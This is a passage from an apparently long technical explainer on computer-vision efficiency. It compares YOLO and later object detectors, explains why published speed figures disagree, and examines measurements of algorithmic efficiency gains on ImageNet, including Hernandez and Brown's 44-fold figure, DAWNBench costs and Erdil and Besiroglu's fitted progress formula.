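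YOLO's lower score came mainly from badly placed boxes, which caused more of its errors than everything else combined. Because each cell could report only one category and two boxes, YOLO missed many small objects in groups, such as birds in a flock. On the VOC 2012 test, it scored 22.7 on bottles, compared with 49.8 for Faster R-CNN, and 81.4 on cats, compared with 88.5. But Fast R-CNN was almost three times as likely as YOLO to put a box around background, perhaps because it classifies each region with little information about the rest of the picture. Redmon and colleagues used YOLO's boxes to adjust the scores of Fast R-CNN's boxes, which raised Fast R-CNN's overall score from 71.8 to 75.0.

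YOLO also lost less accuracy than R-CNN when tested on paintings instead of photographs. Redmon and colleagues trained both detectors to find people in photographs, then tested them on paintings by Picasso. YOLO's score fell from 59.2 on photographs to 53.3 on the paintings, while R-CNN's fell from 54.2 to 10.4. They attribute R-CNN's drop partly to its use of selective search, which is tuned for photographs.

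The loss in accuracy didn't last long. In December 2016, Redmon and Farhadi reported that YOLOv2 scored 76.8 at 67 frames a second, making it faster than the first YOLO and more accurate than the 2015 version of Faster R-CNN. The same trained network could also process pictures of different sizes, so users could choose the balance between speed and accuracy.

### Detectors up to 2026

Several groups have continued the YOLO series, most recently with YOLO26, which the company Ultralytics released in 2026. A second family of detectors uses transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer divides the image into patches, and its attention layers update each patch with a weighted mix of information from all the others. DETR, published in 2020, used this design to produce a fixed number of predictions. Its training matches each real object to exactly one prediction,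 so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no separate step to delete them.

Attention compares every pair of patches in a picture, so large pictures take much more computation. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 640-by-640 picture has 1,600 patches and about 2.6 million pairs. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches but 16 times as many pairs. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a detector that instead goes through the patches in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so four times as many patches need only about four times as much arithmetic. Each pass carries information in only one direction, so the network's 12 blocks alternate between left to right, right to left, top to bottom and bottom to top. Small convolutions mix information between neighbouring patches.

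Feng and colleagues tested whether this faster form of attention harms accuracy by putting ordinary attention back into three of the 12 blocks. The score stayed between 55.4 and 55.6, compared with 55.5 for the original, while the time per picture rose by about 10%.

They also timed GTR and many of its competitors on one RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022. Each table entry gives the score on COCO's average, then the time per picture in milliseconds. Each detector comes in sizes S, M, L and X.

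| Detector | Extra pre-training | S | M | L | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | yes | 47.8; 0.96 | 52.5; 1.47 | 54.3; 1.97 | 56.9; 3.09 |
| RF-DETR (transformer) | yes | 52.9; 1.30 | 54.7; 1.43 | 56.5; 1.97 | 58.6; 3.24 |
| ECDet (transformer) | no | 51.7; 1.65 | 54.3; 2.10 | 57.0; 2.73 | 57.9; 3.02 |
| GTR | no | 50.7; 1.23 | 54.0; 1.46 | 55.5; 1.91 | 56.2; 2.12 |
| GTR | yes | 53.6; 1.23 | 57.3; 1.46 | 58.9; 1.91 | 59.4; 2.12 |

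The extra pre-training uses Objects365, a large collection of pictures with hand-drawn boxes, and adds about three points to GTR's score at every size. This gives GTR the highest accuracy in all four groups, but without it GTR is less accurate than ECDet at every size, though faster. When both have had the extra pre-training, the medium GTR is slightly more accurate than the largest YOLO26 and takes less than half as long.

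GTR also depends on a much larger network. Before training GTR on boxes, Feng and colleagues used a technique called distillation, training its main network to reproduce the final outputs of DINOv3, a large vision model from Meta that they had adapted for detection. When they skipped this step and trained the small GTR on COCO from random starting values, it scored 31.1 instead of 50.7. Running the detector takes a millisecond on one card, but creating it also required training DINOv3, and none of these timings include that compute.

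In 2015, Fast R-CNN scored 19.7 on COCO's average and took 320 milliseconds per picture on a K40, excluding selective search. The small GTR scores 53.6 with extra pre-training and takes about 1.2 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, making it roughly 260 times faster. It performs 33.8 billion operations per picture, about 22 times fewer than the estimated 750 billion for Fast R-CNN. The remaining factor of 12 comes from the newer card, shorter number formats and better software. Both factors are approximate, and if Feng and colleagues count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, they become 11 and 24.

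### Why speeds from different papers disagree

A detector's measured frame rate also depends on the test set-up. The Faster R-CNN paper reports 5 frames a second for the version with VGG-16, while the YOLO paper, by Redmon and colleagues, reports 7 for the same version. YOLO's 45 frames a second is nine times the first figure and 6.4 times the second.

The most obvious factor is the GPU, together with its software. Modern tests usually compile the network first, which combines many small steps into fewer large ones and reduces the time the GPU spends waiting for instructions.

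Numerical precision matters because cards process short numbers faster. Feng and colleagues use 16-bit numbers, whereas 32-bit was the norm when YOLO appeared.

Batch size is the number of pictures a card processes together. Larger batches use more of the card's capacity, so it processes more pictures per second, but they also increase latency, the delay between a picture's arrival and its result. If a card processes eight pictures in 40 milliseconds, it can handle 200 pictures a second, but a camera at 30 frames a second takes more than a quarter of a second to supply those eight pictures. A car that must brake for a pedestrian can't wait that long. Redmon and colleagues therefore processed one picture at a time, as did Feng and colleagues.

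Input resolution affects both speed and accuracy. When Feng and colleagues increased the small GTR's input from 640 by 640 to 1280 by 1280 pixels, its score rose from 53.6 to 57.0 and its running time from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds. The score rose by 6 points for small objects but barely changed for large ones. The larger input required 3.8 times as much arithmetic but took only 2.1 times as long, because it used the GPU more efficiently.

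Finally, timings differ in which steps they cover. *Input Resolution Matters* (Zhang, Machida and Carnevali, 2026) measured the smallest version of YOLO11, a 2024 detector, on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. The network took about 20 milliseconds whatever the size of the original picture, because the software first converts every picture to 640 by 640 pixels. That conversion took between 2 and 7 milliseconds, and processing the output, including removing duplicates, took about 3. For a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the network alone could handle 49 frames a second, but all three steps together allow only 33, not counting the time to load the picture.

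Processing time also varies around these averages from picture to picture. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the network's time had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.7 milliseconds. A system that must finish each frame before the next one arrives therefore has to average more than 30 frames a second to keep up with a 30-frame-a-second camera.

Feng and colleagues' tests remove most of these differences by using one card, 16-bit numbers, one picture at a time and the same compilation method. They time the network and add duplicate removal for the detectors that need it. Their results differ noticeably from the speeds that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't let the information slip away*, list for the same detectors on a T4, an older data-centre card:

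| Detector | On a T4 | On an RTX 4090 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-M | 4.8 ms | 1.43 ms | 3.3 |
| YOLO11-M | 4.7 ms | 2.06 ms | 2.3 |
| RT-DETRv2-M (transformer) | 6.2 ms | 1.74 ms | 3.6 |

YOLO11-M is the fastest of the three on the T4 but the slowest on the RTX 4090, probably because the T4 timings leave out duplicate removal, a step that YOLO11 needs and the other two don't. The small versions support this explanation. YOLOv10-S and YOLO11-S both perform about 22 billion operations per picture, but in Feng and colleagues' tests YOLO11-S takes 1.49 milliseconds and YOLOv10-S takes only 0.93.

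The common protocol still has weaknesses. Feng and colleagues designed one of the competitors and wrote a special GPU routine for its attention layers, which runs four times as fast as the standard library's version at this picture size. They copied the competitors' accuracy from other papers instead of measuring it again. Each size of RF-DETR also runs at a different resolution, because its designers chose the resolution as part of the model. Even so, the times are much more comparable than figures from separate papers, but small differences between detectors shouldn't carry much weight.

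Comparisons of accuracy also need a common protocol. In *TRUE-Colon*, Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLO11, to find polyps in colonoscopy videos, using the same data and input size for all. On selected video clips, Faster R-CNN scored 73.8 and YOLO11 72.4 at the 0.5 overlap threshold, so the older two-stage design was just as accurate in this task. When the group tested the same YOLO11 model on complete, unedited examinations, its score fell to 16.4. Detectors with equal scores on one test may therefore differ widely in usefulness elsewhere.

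### The 2012 cluster beside YOLO

The two systems from the beginning of the story differ in nearly everything except that both process pictures with a neural network.

| | Google's cluster (Le and colleagues) | YOLO (Redmon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn visual features; researchers then searched for a neuron that responds to faces | Draw boxes around 20 kinds of object and name them |
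| Labels | None in training; labelled pictures used to choose and test the neuron | Category labels from ImageNet, then hand-drawn boxes from VOC |
| What the time refers to | Training: 3 days | Inference: about 22 milliseconds per picture |
| Hardware | 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores | One Titan X graphics card |
| Picture size | 200 × 200 pixels | 448 × 448 pixels |
| Accuracy | 81.7% in telling faces from other pictures, where always answering "no face" scores 64.8% | 63.4 mAP on VOC 2007 |

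The hardware counts and times don't give meaningful ratios, because they use different units and compare training with inference. The accuracy figures don't either, because they come from different tests, and the higher figure is for the much easier task.

Peak speeds can at least be compared in the same units. By the earlier estimate, the cluster could reach about 320 trillion FLOP/s, roughly 50 times the Titan X's 6 trillion. This ratio measures how much hardware each group used, not how efficient its method was.

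The apparent trend reverses when inference is compared with inference. Google's 2012 network performs about 2 billion operations in a forward pass. A Titan X processing 45 pictures a second can perform at most 133 billion operations per picture, or about 32 billion at the 24% utilisation of Redmon and Farhadi's later classifier. YOLO therefore probably needed about 16 times as much arithmetic per picture as Google's network. It also did much more with each picture, and its pictures were more than five times as large.

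The compute used to train the two systems can be compared only roughly. If one Titan X ran the week-long first stage of YOLO's training at 24% utilisation, it performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, not counting the later training on bounding boxes. Google's run took perhaps 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Both figures rest on so many assumptions that a twofold difference is too small to interpret, but they do rule out a fall of a thousandfold or more in training compute.

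## Fewer operations for the same accuracy

The training runs described so far differ in task, accuracy and hardware, so they reveal little about how much the methods improved. Researchers measure that by comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. If a new network matches an old one's accuracy with a tenth of the operations, its algorithmic efficiency is ten times as high, whatever chips the two ran on. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* notes that computer scientists have long judged sorting programs this way. The length of the list exactly measures a sorting problem's difficulty, but image recognition has no such measure, so researchers use an accuracy score instead.

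### The 44-fold measurement

Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of AlexNet and 14 later networks on ImageNet and noted when each first matched AlexNet's final top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. The designers of one more network, EfficientNet-b0, supplied this information for it. The 79.1% target is lower than the 81.8% a single AlexNet scored in the 2012 contest, probably because Hernandez and Brown tested only one central crop of each picture.

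They calculated each network's training compute as:

FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

An epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. Including the backward pass, AlexNet's 90 epochs took about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the earlier estimates. EfficientNet-b0 performs 0.78 billion operations per image and reached the target after four epochs, using 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 44 times less than AlexNet.

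The table lists the networks that have held the record. Multiplying the two middle columns of gains gives the total. Hernandez and Brown count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, while the table counts them as two, but this doesn't affect the gains.

| Network | Published | Epochs | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
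| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 1.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 4.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 1.14 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.28 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.28 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.78 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A 44-fold gain is log₂ 44 ≈ 5.5 doublings. AlexNet and EfficientNet appeared 84 months apart, so efficiency doubled about every 84 / 5.5 ≈ 15 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months. Either way, efficiency grew by roughly 70% a year.

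These models reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet performs 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer epochs that training took less than a quarter of the compute. The ShuffleNets perform very few operations per image but needed more epochs than GoogLeNet. EfficientNet-b0 performs nearly three times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2 but needed only a fifth of the epochs.

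Most networks of the period improved much less. VGG-11 took 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, and ResNet-50, one of the most widely used networks of the decade, took 2.2 times less. The SqueezeNet paper reported AlexNet's accuracy with 50 times fewer parameters, but the version that Hernandez and Brown trained took only 3.6 times less compute to train. The 44-fold figure therefore describes the most efficient method available at each date for someone who needed only AlexNet's accuracy.

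### How it combines with cheaper hardware

Hernandez and Brown compare their result with Moore's law, which they take to mean that the price of a FLOP halves every two years. Over seven years, the price falls by a factor of 2^3.5 ≈ 11. Hardware doesn't account for any of their 44-fold reduction, because the 44 is a ratio of operation counts and a faster chip doesn't change how many operations a network needs.

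The savings from fewer operations and cheaper hardware multiply. If a FLOP cost one-eleventh as much in 2019 as in 2012, training EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's accuracy would have cost about one five-hundredth as much as AlexNet's original run. Epoch AI found a slower trend for GPUs, with speed per dollar doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, speed per dollar would have risen 7-fold by 2019, and the combined saving would be about 300-fold. Both estimates assume the two networks use the same share of a chip's peak speed.

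### Where the gains came from

Hernandez and Brown credit five improvements for the reduction in operations. They didn't test each one separately and relied partly on the inventors' claims, though they noted that inventors have an incentive to stress what is new in their work.

MobileNet and ShuffleNet reduce the number of operations with sparser convolutions, in which each filter takes input from fewer values. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each filter takes input from all the values (channels) at every point it covers. The layer described earlier, with 64 filters of 3 by 3 points on a 56-by-56 grid with 64 channels, performs 231 million operations. MobileNet splits this work into two steps. A depth-wise convolution first applies a separate 3-by-3 filter to each channel, which takes 3.6 million operations. A point-wise convolution then mixes the 64 channels at each point separately,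 which takes 25.7 million. Together they perform about an eighth as many operations as the ordinary layer. ShuffleNet also divides the channels into groups in the point-wise step, and each filter mixes only the channels in its group. Four groups would reduce the 25.7 million operations to 6.4 million. ShuffleNet then reorders the channels so that information can pass between groups.

**Batch normalisation.** During training, every change to an early layer also changes the size of the values that later layers receive, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Batch normalisation limits this by rescaling each channel with the formula

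y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of pictures, and γ and β are parameters that the network learns. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Subtracting the mean of 5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 2.24 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier layer doubles all four values, the result stays the same. This stability lets the network take larger training steps. Hernandez and Brown started GoogLeNet and VGG, which predate the technique, at a tenth of the step size that they used for later networks. The inventors of batch normalisation reported that it reduced the operations needed to reach a given accuracy 14-fold. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the network didn't learn at all.

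**Residual connections.** A residual block adds its input to its output, so it computes x + F(x) instead of F(x), and its layers only have to learn a correction to x. During training, the error signal travels backward through the network, and in a plain stack of layers its size changes at every layer. If each layer multiplied it by 0.8, after 50 layers it would have about 1/70,000 of its original strength, and the earliest layers would hardly learn. The addition gives the signal a path back that doesn't shrink it. Both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use residual connections.

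A network built for high accuracy is larger than a modest target requires. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 by reducing its depth 1.4-fold, its width 1.2-fold and the image resolution 1.3-fold. Compute per image is proportional to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so it should have fallen about 3.4-fold. But training the smaller network to AlexNet's accuracy took only 2.1 times less compute than training the full-size one, which implies that it needed more epochs.

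**Architecture search.** A program found the EfficientNet design by searching many possible networks for those with the best balance between accuracy and number of operations. EfficientNet-b0 needed 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2. That comparison counts only the final training run, not the compute used for the search.

No one can divide the 44-fold gain neatly among these causes. Hernandez and Brown suggest crediting sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain, because the network's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration. Dividing ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain by 4.3 would leave a 5.8-fold gain for batch normalisation and residual connections together, which is less than the 14-fold gain reported for batch normalisation alone. The improvements evidently overlap, and the size of each depends on the network. It is also doubtful that sparsity explains GoogLeNet's gain,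 since GoogLeNet performed more operations per image than AlexNet and saved compute only by training for fewer epochs.

### How firm the number is

The measured gain depends on how efficiently AlexNet was trained, because a wasteful baseline makes every later network look better. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. The doubling time would have changed less, from about 15 months to 17.

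The learning-rate schedule matters more. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and it usually falls during training. AlexNet's schedule cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. With similar sudden cuts, many of the later networks reached the target at epoch 31, just after the first cut, so the measurement depended largely on the schedule. Hernandez and Brown therefore lowered the rate smoothly for all the networks they trained except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 8 epochs with the smooth schedule, whereas 31 epochs would have used more compute than AlexNet.

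The smooth schedule is defensible because the later networks' usual settings aim for the best final accuracy rather than for reaching 79.1% as early as possible, and further tuning to reach that accuracy sooner could only have increased the measured gain. But a factor of two or more can then depend on a setting that has little to do with a network's design. EfficientNet-b0's result also depends on such a setting. Its designers shortened the warm-up, an initial period with a low learning rate, from five epochs to one for this test, and the network then finished in four epochs. One more epoch would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 35-fold.

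Hernandez and Brown also tried a stricter target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. They report that EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of EfficientNet, reached it with 10 times less compute, and that efficiency at this level doubled every 17 months. But OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of record results, gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, which would be a 23-fold gain. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day.) The figure for EfficientNet-b1 appears to leave out the backward pass. The network needed 71 epochs and performs about as many operations per image as AlexNet, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*. Including the backward pass raises its total to about 2.2 teraflop/s-days and reduces the gain to seven- or eightfold. Over the four years that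 Hernandez and Brown assume, this is a doubling about every 16 months, close to their estimate. The rates at their two targets agree, but other targets may give different rates, since *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the rate can vary about tenfold between easy and difficult ones.

Inference improved at a similar pace. Five years after AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The ShuffleNet in the table uses only 5.5 times fewer operations per image than AlexNet, so this version must have been smaller. The best network for inference is the one that reaches the target accuracy with the fewest operations per image, even if it learns slowly. For training, a larger network that reaches the target in fewer epochs can be better.

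The same efficiency can also raise accuracy. EfficientNet-b1 and AlexNet perform about the same number of operations per image, but EfficientNet-b1's first guess is right for 79.1% of images, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet. The 79.1% target allows five guesses per image, so it matches EfficientNet-b1's score only by coincidence.

Progress was faster in the other tasks Hernandez and Brown examined. In English-to-French translation, a transformer matched a system from three years earlier using 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched the Go program AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute about a year later, and OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 video game program to the same skill with 5 times less after two months. The last two comparisons are weak evidence of a long-term rate because they cover short periods and each mostly reflects the work of a single research group, which could remove waste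 from its own first attempt.

The factor of 44 is an underestimate for several reasons. The public version of AlexNet used better starting parameters than the original, which improved the baseline. The count also excludes savings from shorter number formats and better use of GPUs. Above all, because it starts with AlexNet, it excludes whatever AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think that saving may be larger than the one they measured.

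### Why fewer operations can take just as long

As the timings of Darknet-53 and ResNet-152 showed, running time depends on utilisation as well as on the number of operations, so a design that halves both the operations and the utilisation saves no time. Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared EfficientNet with ConvNeXt, a later network, on an Nvidia A5000 card. EfficientNet needed fewer operations for the same accuracy but took longer, because it ran at only 5% to 8% of the card's peak speed, while ConvNeXt reached up to 35%.

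The main reason is memory traffic. A GPU usually runs one layer at a time, reading the layer's input from memory and writing its output back. Sparse convolutions reduce the arithmetic between these two steps, but the input and output stay the same size. The A5000 can perform roughly 150 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so a layer that performs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle for part of the time.

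In the 56-by-56 layer with 64 channels, the input and output each take up about 0.4 million bytes in 16-bit numbers. Moving both takes as much time as performing 120 million operations. The ordinary convolution performs 231 million operations, so arithmetic is the bottleneck and the card can run near its peak. MobileNet's two steps perform only 29 million operations, an eighth as many, but each step has to read and write a full grid. Moving that data takes as much time as performing 240 million operations, so MobileNet's version saves no time.

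Measurements agree with this estimate. *HALP* (2021) reports that depth-wise convolutions take almost as long on a GPU as ordinary ones, despite needing far fewer operations. *Run, Don't Walk* (2023) found a similar problem on other processors. It tested an alternative that needs a sixteenth of the operations of an ordinary convolution. The alternative performed 10.5 times as many operations per second as depth-wise convolution on a GPU, 6.2 times as many on a CPU and 22.8 times as many on an ARM processor, the type common in phones.

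MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, which set every record after 2014 in Hernandez and Brown's series, all depend on depth-wise convolutions. They therefore probably reduced time much less than they reduced operations. If AlexNet used 33% of a chip's peak (OpenAI's usual assumption for GPUs) and EfficientNet-b0 used 7%, a 44-fold reduction in operations would make training only about nine times as fast. This is only an illustration, because Lavin measured inference rather than training.

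Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Lavin wrote GPU programs that run all the layers of a block together and keep the intermediate values on the chip. In the example above, this would halve the memory traffic by not writing the first step's output to memory and reading it back. ConvFirst, a network he designed for these programs, used 47% to 55% of the card's peak and ran about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at equal accuracy. A reduction in operations may therefore bring its full benefit only years later, once someone has written suitable software.

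### DAWNBench and the dollar cost

*DAWNBench*, a competition run by the Stanford DAWN research group, measured the time and money needed to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), entrants could change the network, the training method, the software and the hardware. Hernandez and Brown cite a 184-fold fall in cost, from $2,323 to $12.60.

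They date the $12.60 result to September 2017, which is a year too early. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) says the competition began in November 2017. Stanford DAWN's list of entries dates the organisers' own starting entries to October 2017 and the $12.60 result to September 2018. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) gives the correct period for the fall, which took 11 months.

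| Date | Network | Hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323.39 |
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| March 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 12 hours 27 minutes | $82.07 |
| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 8 hours 53 minutes | $58.53 |
| April 2018 | AmoebaNet-D | Google Cloud TPU | 7 hours 29 minutes | $49.30 |
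| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |
| March 2020 | ResNet-50 | Alibaba Cloud GPU server | 22 minutes | $7.43 |

Part of the 184-fold fall comes from the choice of starting point. The organisers submitted two entries in the same month, and the fall was 88-fold when measured from the cheaper one. Both entries used ResNet-152, which requires about three times as many operations per image as ResNet-50, the model most later entrants chose.

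Between March and September 2018, Google reduced the cost of training the same network on its TPU, a chip made for neural networks, by a factor of 6.5. Training became 4.5 times as fast, and the hourly price fell from about $6.60 to $4.60. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, attributes a 1.4-fold speedup between March and April to an update of Google's TensorFlow software. Switching from ResNet-50 to AmoebaNet-D, a network found by architecture search, reduced the cost by a factor of only 1.19 on the same hardware.

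The cost also fell very unevenly. It dropped 184-fold in 11 months, halving about every six weeks, but only 1.7-fold in the next 18 months. Entrants had quickly removed most of the waste in the starting entries. The record for training time is an even worse measure of efficiency. By September 2018, one team had cut training from ten days to 18 minutes, a factor of 808, but it used 16 servers and the cost fell only about ninefold.

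Coleman and colleagues found that even some of the winning entries used only about a tenth of their hardware's available speed. In one entry that used 16-bit numbers, the GPU spent about 85% of its time on steps that didn't use its tensor cores. Batch normalisation was part of the problem, because it performs few operations but has to read and write a whole grid of values, like a sparse convolution. When Coleman and colleagues removed it from ResNet-50, along with the simple function that turns negative values into zero, the GPU performed about 20% more operations per second. Batch normalisation saves a great deal of compute by reducing the number of epochs, but it makes each epoch slower than its FLOP count suggests.

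The entries' accuracy was mostly genuine. On 2,864 new photographs from Flickr, they scored between 91.3% and 92.6%, close to the 92.2% of a conventionally trained ResNet-50. But several only just passed the competition's 93% threshold, and when Coleman and colleagues repeated one of them five times, it reached the threshold only three times.

### After 2019

No one appears to have extended the AlexNet-level series beyond EfficientNet-b0. OpenAI said it would keep tracking the records and invited other researchers to submit results, but its *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) was last updated on 1 June 2020 and has no entry from after May 2019. DAWNBench stopped accepting entries in March 2020. The 16-month doubling time therefore applies to 2012 to 2019, and there is no direct evidence that it continued.

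Researchers have since applied the same approach to more general AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older model's estimated capability with less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold in Hernandez and Brown's series. But these estimates cover different tasks and much larger models, so they can't fill the gap in the ImageNet data.

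The closest continuation in image recognition uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) compares the time different methods need to reach 94% accuracy, converted to seconds on one Nvidia A100. A method from 2019 took about 10.4 seconds, one from 2023 took 6.3 and the new one takes 3.29. The time fell about threefold in five years, halving roughly every three years. Measuring from DAWNBench's final winner, which needed the equivalent of 32 seconds, would overstate the fall as tenfold, because that entry spread the work over eight GPUs to finish sooner rather than to save compute. These figures measure time instead of FLOP, so they include gains from using the GPU better, and CIFAR-10 is a much smaller and easier test than ImageNet.

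## Why the measured rate depends on the accuracy chosen

The 16-month doubling time describes progress towards a single target, AlexNet's accuracy. A different target can give a different rate, even for the same networks. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. The old method may need far more compute to reach a hard target, or may never reach it, so the saving looks very large or has no finite value. A well-known forecast of AI timelines relied on the AlexNet-level trend, so it matters how strongly the choice of target affects the rate.

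### One pair of methods, many rates

Suppose an old method's accuracy, in per cent, is 80 − 40/√C, where C is the training compute in some convenient unit. A method published four years later reaches 90 − 40/√C. Both improve with more compute, but the old one can never quite reach 80%. To get 70%, the old method needs 40/√C to equal 10, so C is 16. The new method needs it to equal 20, so C is 4, and the gain is fourfold. Other targets give other gains:

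| Target accuracy | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 41 months |
| 70% | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 months |
| 75% | 64 | 7.1 | 9 | 15 months |
| 79% | 1,600 | 13 | 121 | 7 months |
| 85% | out of reach | 64 | no finite value | none |

A single efficiency gain would describe these two methods only if the new one needed the same fraction of the old one's compute at every accuracy. For instance, a new method that reached 80 − 20/√C would need a quarter of the old one's compute at every accuracy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats an efficiency gain as a function of compute, so any single multiplier gives the gain at only one level of compute.

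Similarly, in the ImageNet measurements, Hernandez and Brown found that VGG-11 took more compute than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach, but its final accuracy was higher. VGG-11 could therefore reach a target slightly above the limit of the AlexNet they trained. A larger AlexNet might have reached that target too, but the compute required is unknown.

Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, a game-playing program from 2013, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Where comparing compute at equal performance would give an "astronomical number", they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

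The doubling times measured at AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracy agree closely, but each comparison began with a network that could easily reach its target accuracy. Neither required working out how much compute a 2012 method would need to match ResNet-50, which would be the difficult case.

### A formula that covers every accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, tried to avoid picking a target at all. They collected the accuracy, training compute, training data and date of more than a hundred image networks from the previous decade, and fitted one formula to all of them:

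P = σ(α₀ + α_year × t + α_compute × ln C) × σ(β₀ + β_year × t + β_data × ln D)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the predicted top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- C is the training compute, D is the amount of training data, and t is the number of years since 2012.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is 0.88.
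- α_compute and β_data set how much more compute or more data helps.
- α_year and β_year set how much a later date helps when compute and data stay the same. Erdil and Besiroglu interpret this as the effect of better algorithms.
- α₀ and β₀ set the starting levels.

The first factor depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since 2012. The second depends on effective data, defined similarly. Because accuracy is the product of the two factors, it can't exceed either of them. If the data factor is 0.80, no amount of compute will raise accuracy above 80%, and the old method in the invented example was limited in the same way.

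When both factors are close to 1, the formula comes down to a simpler one for the error rate:

1 − P ≈ A / C^α_compute + B / D^β_data

Here A and B shrink as algorithms improve. One part of the error falls with compute and the other with data. This is the usual form of a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's performance from its compute, or from its size and training data.

The rate of progress follows from two coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate α_year at 0.159 and α_compute at 0.154. One year of better algorithms therefore adds 0.159 to the sum inside the first factor, while multiplying compute by k adds 0.154 × ln k. The two are equal when

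ln k = 0.159 / 0.154 ≈ 1.03, so k ≈ 2.8.

The compute required falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, so the halving time is 12 × ln 2 / 1.03 ≈ 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe effective compute as expanding by about 101% a year. The 1.01 is an exponent, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling.

Their headline figure is nine months rather than eight because it is the average halving time from many fits of the formula, each to a random sample from their list of networks. Slow rates raise this average more than fast rates lower it. For example, if one sample gave half the usual rate and another gave one and a half times the usual rate, their halving times would be about 16 and 5 months, which average nearly 11.

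The 95% interval is very wide, running from 4 to 25 months. Over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet, the compute needed would fall about 10-fold if it halved every 25 months, about 650-fold if it halved every nine months, and about two million-fold if it halved every four months. As Erdil and Besiroglu point out, the interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. It also includes the two years of Moore's law, so although the central estimate is much faster than hardware progress, the true rate could be slightly slower than hardware progress.

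### Dividing the credit

The fitted formula can also estimate how much of the improvement between two networks came from better algorithms, how much from more compute and how much from more data, but the estimates depend on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose the formula predicts 60% accuracy for an old network, 68% with newer algorithms alone, 66% with more compute alone and 80% with both. Algorithms then account for 8 of the 20 points gained if they are counted first and 14 if they are counted second, and compute accounts for the rest.

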